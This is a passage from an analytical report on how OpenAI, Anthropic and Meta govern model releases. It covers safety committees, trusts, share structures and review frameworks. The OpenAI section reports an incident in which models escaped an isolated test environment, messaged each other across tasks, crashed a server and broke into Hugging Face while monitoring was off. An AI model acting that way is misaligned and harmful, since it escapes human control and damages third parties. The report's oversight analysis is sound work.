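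3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can reject the group's recommendation.
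6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports from the company's leaders. Under the framework the board can then reverse the decision, and under the 2025 agreements the committee can itself halt the release.

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than steps 2 to 4 may suggest. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final word within the group. They can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. Its recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The rules would allow a chief executive to release the model against the group's advice, and only the directors could then intervene. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the group has recommended against a release or how often leaders have rejected its advice.

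The framework's full process applies only when a model might plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risk, so a minor update can usually rely on earlier work. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The framework also covers only very large harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would not cover a chatbot that worsened some users' depression. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's job also includes the effects of AI on people's mental health. The committee could therefore object to a model that the Safety Advisory Group had no reason to examine, but it would need evidence from another source.

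### Two formal requests for delay

In the autumn of 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever held up a release. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. He answered the question on 12 May 2026, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. In the transcript passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He testified that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

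The two formal requests are objections, but the record of them is incomplete because the coalition found no information about when or why the committee made them, and the models are not publicly known. The committee gained its power to delay in September 2024, so it probably made both requests in the 20 months before Kolter testified. That rules out the delays to Astra, a later model, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. The committee may have caused a delay that OpenAI announced within those 20 months, but Kolter's testimony isn't enough to attribute any particular delay to it.

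The committee's requests for data are harder to classify. They don't count as objections because the committee was asking for more test results, not for a change to the model or its release date. But they also delayed releases, and there were apparently more of them than objections. Counting only formal objections would miss much of the committee's effect on the release schedule. The delays may also reflect badly on the company if its staff kept sending the committee incomplete evidence.

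The lack of pushback suggests that OpenAI was responsive. It would be stronger evidence if the length of the delays were known, since a company can easily accept a delay of a few days. The committee might also have requested only delays that it expected management to accept. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, but the agreements also let the committee require them, which makes its requests hard to refuse.

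Kolter testified under oath, which makes his account more reliable than a press statement. But he was describing his own committee, at a trial where OpenAI had good reason to show that its nonprofit still had influence. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, though the verdict doesn't confirm everything each witness said. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of OpenAI, accepted the testimony and rated the company compliant with the condition on halting releases.

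How often the committee meets is unknown. In 2024 OpenAI promised it "regular reports" on current and future models but gave no schedule. Leaders brief it on major releases, so it presumably has more to do when OpenAI releases models more often. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests the committee looks at models before release, which the framework doesn't explicitly require.

### The Hugging Face incident

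The power to halt a release is of little use when a model causes harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain argues that the company could have foreseen and avoided this. Its account, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, includes several missed chances:

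- In May, staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but didn't understand how significant this was.
- On 27 June, the people responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity test. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. The coalition does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. The committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could have acted if it had known.

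Even a well-informed committee of part-time directors could hardly have made the 27 June decision itself, but it could have set rules beforehand, such as when staff must stop a test and which incidents they must report to the directors. Whether it had done so is also unknown. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

OpenAI's monitoring software had not been running on the tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to OpenAI having underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI gave a fuller reply on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it had paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. The software now alerts the safety, security and research teams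 if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

This new rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June by making uncertainty a reason to stop. The announcement doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, so it's unclear whether the committee demanded the changes or management made them on its own after a public failure.

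### The dispute over the framework

OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, the company's main security document according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain welcomed the revision but thought it came too late. The 2025 version still describes OpenAI's old corporate structure and leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

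The coalition's more serious complaint is that OpenAI improvised safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold when it needed them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. It had not yet specified safeguards for such a model, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the old framework. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it considered the result good enough for release.

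The coalition is right about the order of events. The safeguards could still be good, but the people judging them had no standard set in advance. That makes the committee's job harder, since it is easier to insist on a delay when a model has failed a published test. The coalition also criticised OpenAI for leaving the framework unchanged for 17 months despite a promise of yearly reviews. This complaint is weaker, because OpenAI had promised only to review and "potentially update" the framework, and could have kept that promise without changing it.

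The two sides also disagree about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The coalition calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits, among other things, the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI had already said, when it published the document, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

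Both descriptions can be accurate. The practical difference is that California can fine OpenAI for breaching the newer framework. The chief executive might break only a voluntary policy by bypassing the Safety Advisory Group, but if he released a model that the Safety and Security Committee had halted, OpenAI would be violating its agreements with the attorneys general.

### Staff and outside expertise

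In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the known ones work mostly on grants and general operations.

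Taylor gave OpenAI's view in his trial testimony, calling the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and saying the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A practical argument for this arrangement is that the company has the models and the researchers who test them. But it makes the committee depend on the people it is supposed to check, much as OpenAI's directors once relied on Altman to tell them what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. A chair who is an expert in machine learning is more likely to notice when a test is missing, and Kolter's many requests for data suggest that he and his colleagues noticed such gaps.

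On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the committee and the Foundation's board. He researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem, but he wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

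Christiano's appointment may also meet a condition set by the attorneys general. The Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and Christiano mentioned joining only the Foundation's board. His appointment doesn't replace full-time staff, because he also has to rely on others for information.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report was right, the change affected the beginning of the review process, where staff produce the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group and the directors rely on.

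OpenAI has also lost experienced safety staff. Not For Private Gain reported significant turnover among them, and the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, its members included the head of safety systems at the time. The departures don't show that anyone bypassed or ignored the committee.

In October 2026, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, complained to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, a week after losing their jobs. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they denied leaking to the press and said they had stayed within their roles when working with outside organisations. They warned that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have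 had reasons it did not share with them. But the committee has no known staff of its own and depends heavily on employees willing to report bad news, so it has reason to investigate even if the dismissals were justified. It doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

The three also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Their findings could give the committee evidence that management did not produce.

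## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its board safety committee

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, was earlier one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust cannot normally halt a release, but it elects most of Anthropic's directors and must approve one kind of safety decision. A separate committee of directors helps oversee model safety. Neither the trust nor this committee appears to have a public meeting schedule or to have made a public objection.

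### A stockholder with no money at stake

In an ordinary US company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this makes directors put stockholders' financial interests first, even if a product could harm people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business took in 2025, so its directors could weigh the public interest against profit. But they didn't have to answer to anyone who represented the public, so Anthropic created the trust as "a different kind of stockholder" to which they would.

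The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which have no economic value but let it elect and remove directors. In 2023 Anthropic planned for the trust to elect more directors in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents adding a trust to a public benefit corporation as the company's main innovation.

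The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it serves a goal rather than particular people. Its goal is the same as Anthropic's, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. This trust has no particular person as its beneficiary, so it matters a good deal who else can enforce its terms.

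*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's share-offering documents expressly deny the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Anthropic expected them to focus on rare decisions with extreme stakes. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than always rushing to be first.

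Trustees also receive notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice doesn't give the trustees a veto, but it does give them time to act through the directors they elected.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Christiano, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development nonprofit Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. They were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Of the five, only Shah is still in office.

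The membership of both the trust and the board changed several times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 January | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins the trust; Bahl and Robinson leave | Three trustees |
| 14 April | The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to the board | Trust-elected directors hold four of seven seats |
| 22 May | Jay Kreps, a trust-elected director, resigns | Three of six sitting directors |
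| July | Ben Bernanke joins the trust | Four trustees |
| August | Cuéllar leaves for a job at Anthropic | Three trustees |
| October | Christopher Stubbs joins the trust | Four trustees, one seat empty |

When Anthropic (2026) announced the January changes, Bahl and Robinson both praised the leadership's commitment to safety. Their statements may be less than frank because the company published them, but they give no sign that either trustee left in protest.

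The trustees now choose new members "in consultation with the company", Anthropic said when Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined. That gives management some influence, though less than if it filled the seats itself. Trustees hold no shares, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. One person told Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that this pay amounts to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Axon paid the members of its old board far less. Trustees could fear losing such a well-paid post, but it helps that their fellow trustees decide who keeps it.

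Cuéllar's move is a more obvious problem for independence. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who spent about seven months as a trustee before becoming Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work on the trust. But an executive post can be worth far more than a trustee's fee, and seeing a colleague get one gives other trustees some reason to stay on good terms with management. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that risk.

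The remaining trustees have less direct expertise in AI safety than the founding group, which included Christiano, who had made AI alignment his career. Shah works in global health, Bernanke is an economist and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Anthropic cited the growing overlap between AI and national security when he joined. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters mainly because trustees may have to judge a technical argument about a model's risks, as well as pick directors.

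### A majority with an empty seat

The April appointment of Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave the trust its majority, as Anthropic announced at the time. The other trust-elected directors were Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Anthropic hadn't said who chose Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have.

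Anthropic met its original 2027 deadline, but the trust could probably have had a majority much sooner. An update to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a schedule under which the trust would elect three of the five directors by November 2024. If Anthropic kept to that schedule, about 17 months passed before the trustees made full use of their main power. Finding good directors takes time, and the delay might mean only that the trustees were choosy or content with the existing board.

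The trust's directors held a majority of the sitting board for 38 days. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, Kreps left on 22 May, leaving the board split three to three. The trust had still not filled the seat on 7 October, when loops described the company's structure. Anthropic's filings describe the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members, which is accurate even when a seat is empty.

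The vacancy matters because, under the charter loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties. If the three trust-elected directors wanted to delay a model and the other three (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi) wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would decide as chief executive. A fourth trust-elected director who also wanted a delay would make the vote four to three for delay. The tie-break does not apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest, which presumably covers a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would still not be a majority.

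The trustees can end this situation whenever they like by appointing someone. Management isn't known to have stood in their way.

### What the share offering changes

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It describes a new arrangement of voting power that takes effect around the time of the sale. The first amendment, filed a week later, had the same governance structure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposes to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

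The company would have five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | General matters, with up to 49.9% of the vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the trust doesn't elect |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
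| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Class F is a single share. The founders need it to keep control because they own relatively little of the company. Weinberg and Pau reported that Dario Amodei owns only about 2%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares, which would let the other stockholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

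Together, the trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board, whereas the 2023 design guaranteed investors one director. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted additional approval requirements for one of the trust's four seats, so the trustees may not be able to fill it alone.

The trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust's control, meant partly to check management, has thus made it easier for an executive to help choose directors, although the trust still votes on its own seats.

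The filing also changes who could overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic included them because an untested structure might need repair, which is sensible, but they could also have let investors remove a trust that opposed them. Once Class F exists, outside investors can't form even a simple majority in a general vote without the founders.

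The founders are now the more likely threat to the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they can overrule it if employees join them. Employees might refuse, since many people join Anthropic because they care about its mission. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that employees' votes come through Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. But staff also tend to be loyal to founders and to have money in the company. Anthropic's structure would give a formal vote to the kind of alliance between founders and staff that restored Altman at OpenAI.

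Outside shareholders will find it hard to defend the trust in court. Sharma explained that under the trust agreement, an investor or group can sue only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year, and it must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. At November's proposed prices, all of Anthropic's shares would be worth roughly $1.2 trillion. Even if half of them carried no vote, the threshold would be about $60 billion, which only a handful of investors could reach alone.

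The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share each have the right to enforce the agreement. So if the founders and the company broke it, the trustees would probably have to sue them or hope that some very large shareholders did. Sharma cautioned that the threshold applies only to enforcing the trust and doesn't take away shareholders' other legal remedies.

### The board's safety and risk committee

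Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. In late October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so no founder or investor representative sat on the committee.

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies have to show a regulator that a product is safe enough before selling it, and a director used to that process may notice when evidence is missing. But neither member is an AI researcher, so they have to rely on staff or outside experts more than Kolter does at OpenAI.

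In Sharma's account of the filing, the committee has a part in oversight, which is a weaker role than OpenAI's committee has on paper. The filing says Anthropic makes development and release decisions case by case. Before each release, its Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic may then delay the model, withhold it from general use, or restrict access to it, as it did with Mythos Preview. It isn't clear whether the committee could insist on any of these steps if the chief executive disagreed.

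With two members, the committee can meet at short notice and agree quickly. It would also lose half its members if one director resigned, as Kreps did in May.

### Who approves a risk report

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company writes risk reports on the dangers of its models and its plans for dealing with them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans to develop or release a model are acceptable. The ordinary process is similar to OpenAI's, except that OpenAI's directors have an explicit power to stop the release afterwards.

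Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve a risk report that relies heavily on a comparison with other developers. Suppose tests suggested that a new model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. If Anthropic argued that its safeguards make the danger small, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. If it argued instead that rivals already sell equally dangerous models, so one more would add little risk, the board and the trust would each have to approve the report.

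An extra check makes sense here. The comparison may be correct, but every developer could use it to justify a release it would otherwise consider too dangerous, and each release would make the next easier to defend. Executives competing with those developers are poorly placed to judge whether the argument has gone too far.

Anthropic isn't known to have used the joint approval. In its risk report on the situation in July 2026, it described the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Calling a risk low in absolute terms doesn't seem to require the approval. But the rule applies when an argument relies "heavily" on comparison, and it isn't clear who decides whether one does. If management decides, it has an incentive to call a risk low rather than ask two more bodies for permission.

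Sharma asked a related question about who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it goes ahead. A written explanation of why each report did or didn't need joint approval would let the trustees check for themselves. Murati had to check at OpenAI without such an explanation.

The rule could soon become important. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that triggers extra safety rules. Mowshowitz thought the company's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if this failed. He also understood the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier development on its own. A company that reasons this way will probably soon compare its own risks with its competitors'.

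Anthropic's financial commitments add to the pressure. Rijo reported that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The chief executive who judges the risk reports also has to bring in enough revenue to meet those commitments, and a long delay would make that harder.

### How good the evidence is

Trustees and directors can judge a risk report only as well as its evidence allows. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an independent assessment of one part of that evidence. The review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

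METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. This should worry anyone who has to approve the next report, because the main reason for confidence weakens as models improve. A conclusion that was reasonable in July could be wrong a few months later even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

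METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A trustee who read "low risk" in a later report would therefore need to ask whether the tests could have detected a higher one. None of the four trustees is an AI safety researcher, so they would probably need outside help to do that well.

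After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outside evaluator see them. It isn't known whether the trustees saw the same examples. If they received only the public version, METR knew more about the weaknesses of Anthropic's monitoring than the people who elect most of the company's board.

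METR published its review about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. Unless the approvers see a draft, an outside review that late can improve the next report but can't affect decisions already made based on the current one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also said it will accept evaluators embedded in the company, who could give the trustees and the committee an independent view much earlier.

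### Meetings and objections

How often the trust meets is unknown. Weinberg and Pau's source said trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. If so, they may hear about a problem before they receive a formal report on it. But their advice is private, so outsiders can't tell when they gave any or whether the company followed it.

The trust's appointments of directors are its only actions that the public can date. They show that the trustees have been active, but not that they have objected to anything. No objection by the trust or the safety and risk committee is public, whereas OpenAI's committee is known to have requested a delay twice.

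The best-known dissent at Anthropic came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported the resignation, which drew a surge of public attention to AI risks. Coxon did not sit on a review body, so the warning doesn't count as an objection by the trust or the committee. It is not known whether Coxon raised these concerns with either of them first.

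The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. METR also thinks the present risk is low, because the models are limited. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed that the danger is serious, but only Coxon left the company. A trustee's resignation would be easier to interpret, since trustees have some formal power they can use before resigning.

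### Is the trust powerless?

The main complaints in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* were that Anthropic hadn't published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. According to the post, Anthropic "has not publicly demonstrated" that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The complaint about secrecy was fair for a long time. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque because its rules were not public. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to the S-1. Disclosure took about three years and came only with a planned share sale, but outsiders can now check the rules.

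Anthropic's answer to the second complaint has changed. In 2023 it defended the stockholders' power to override the trust as a safeguard for an experiment, and one that would become harder to use over time. Some outsiders still saw investors' ability to end the trust as a serious weakness in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that drew attention to it. Even so, the paper described Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI. The founders' new share greatly reduces the danger from outside investors, but does so by giving more power to people who run the company.

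The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, so if it fills its seats, it can replace the majority that oversees the chief executive. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can also refuse at least one kind of risk report. "Powerless" is therefore too strong a description. But the *Wall Street Journal* article overstated the trust's power if it meant that the trust can generally block important decisions, since according to the S-1, it has no authority over management or strategy.

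The critic asked for a demonstration, but there is no known case in which the trustees, or the directors they chose, made Anthropic do something its founders opposed. The founders and trustees may have agreed on everything important, which is quite possible since the company picked the first trustees for their concern about AI's risks. Or the trustees may never have tried to overrule the founders.

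## Meta and xAI: release decisions without a public review board

Neither Meta nor xAI has a publicly known counterpart to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Meta, two executives approve new models. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, does not name the decision-maker in its safety framework. Meta funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, which has a far longer public record of objections than the bodies at Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. But the board rules on what people post on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, and has no part in releasing models.

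### What the Oversight Board can do

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018 after scandals over privacy and hate speech, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals over a post can ask the board to hear the case. Its ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta can reject these recommendations but commits to answering each one publicly within 60 days, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026).

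The board is therefore advisory on policy, but an irrevocable trust protects its funding, so Meta can't withdraw money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. Schuett and colleagues recommended this kind of indirect funding. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records a further $30 million from Meta to fund operations through 2027. After that the board will need more money, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

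The board published 65 decisions in 2024, more than one a week, though 31 were summary decisions. It also made 48 recommendations. It received more than 558,000 appeals that year, so it could hear only a tiny fraction of them.

Many of the recommendations suit an objection record because each has a date, a specific request and a public reply. On 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a fabricated video that purported to show an attack on Israel during its conflict with Iran in June 2025. The board asked Meta to improve its labels for deceptive AI content and put its rules in a new, comprehensive policy (Oversight Board, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, 2026).

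Meta replied on 8 May, 59 days later, and refused to create a separate standard for AI-generated content. Of the six other recommendations it answered that day, it accepted three in part, promised to assess two and said it was already doing the other. One of the three it partly accepted could change Meta's own AI products, since the board wanted invisible watermarks on everything people make with them.

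Meta has to respond to the board by the deadline, but it can put off deciding what to do. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and in April the board criticised the overhaul and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). On 20 June Meta said it was assessing the feasibility of at least five of them, including one to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy. When Meta updated its table almost a year later, it still listed all five as under assessment. Meta may well need that long to study how the new rules affect human rights, but it shouldn't need that long to decide whether to remove one word.

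### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

Meta and the Oversight Board both publish counts, but they define success differently. Meta's latest figure is in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. The board's figures come from its annual report and its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025).

| Date of count | Who counted | Recommendations | What counts as success | Share |
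| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | The board | 317 | Published information shows that Meta carried it out, at least in part | 34% |
| August 2025 | The board | 317 | Meta has carried it out, is working on it or reports that it already does it | 74% |
| December 2025 | The board | More than 300 | Meta has "implemented" it | 75% |
| 31 December 2025 | Meta | 326 | Meta has committed to doing it or to exploring whether it can | 80% |

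The 34% is the strictest figure. It consists of 60 recommendations that Meta demonstrably carried out in full and 47 it carried out in part. For another 47, Meta said it had done the work or was already doing it, but published no proof. Meta declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26.

Meta's 80% includes recommendations that it has only promised to look into, and by the board's count it had already declined 12 after looking into them. The board's 75% is also generous, since it is hard to reconcile with the August figures unless "implemented" covers unfinished work and claims that outsiders can't check. The board benefits from looking influential and Meta benefits from looking responsive, so the least flattering figure is probably the most reliable.

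Meta can also mark a recommendation as complete without meeting the board's test for it. For example, the board recommended that researchers who had used CrowdTangle, Meta's discontinued tool for studying posts, get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of the former users and showed how long they had waited. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, but marked the recommendation "complete" because it had improved the application process. Meta did label this as partial implementation, but a reader who counts only completed items would miss that.

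Meta's table lists another 21 replies between January and 5 June 2026. Meta accepted four recommendations in full and nine in part, promised to assess three, and described four as existing work. It refused only one outright, the separate standard for AI content. Partial acceptance seems to be its usual answer.

The Oversight Board has changed Meta's AI-related practices. Meta began labelling AI-made or altered content in May 2024 after the board recommended it, and Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items over 29 days that October. But the board acknowledges that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

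### Who approves Meta's models

Meta puts new models through a separate process in which no outsider has a vote. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes this process and covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. An earlier version referred to "senior decision-makers" in a centralised review, while the current one specifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

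Staff usually begin by testing the model without its safeguards. The two officers use the results to rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate and below. Meta may release a high-risk model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk is critical, Meta must also keep the risks of further development within acceptable levels. Research and product teams then review the remaining risk, with specialists from other fields if necessary. Finally, an officer approves the model, asks for more tests, or requires stronger safeguards.

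It isn't clear whether the director can approve a model alone. One passage lets either the director or the Chief AI Officer decide, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who would probably decide any dispute.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. In 2025 Meta made Alexandr Wang its Chief AI Officer and put him in charge of the division that builds its models. An executive with both jobs has to judge whether his own division's models are safe enough to release. OpenAI's chief executive has a similar conflict, but a committee of directors can halt a release. Meta's directors oversee product and regulatory compliance in general, but the framework gives them no specific vote on a model.

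Meta's procedure for complaints has the same weakness. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection against retaliation, but the reports will go to an internal governance team and the same two officers. If an employee reported that the Chief AI Officer had wrongly approved a model, that officer would be among those receiving the complaint. The governance team could still act on it if the team is independent enough.

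Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release. The report should include test results, safeguards, the reasons for the decision and the internal process behind it. Meta may redact trade secrets but will explain redactions where it safely can. It also promises preliminary assessments before it tests a more dangerous model on a small percentage of users. A rule like this could have covered Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

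Muse Spark, a model Meta announced on 8 April 2026, was an early test of the framework. Meta said the model had undergone extensive evaluation under the updated rules (Fortune, 2026). But Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced those rules the same day, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta had settled them before it saw the model's results.

### The chatbot rules

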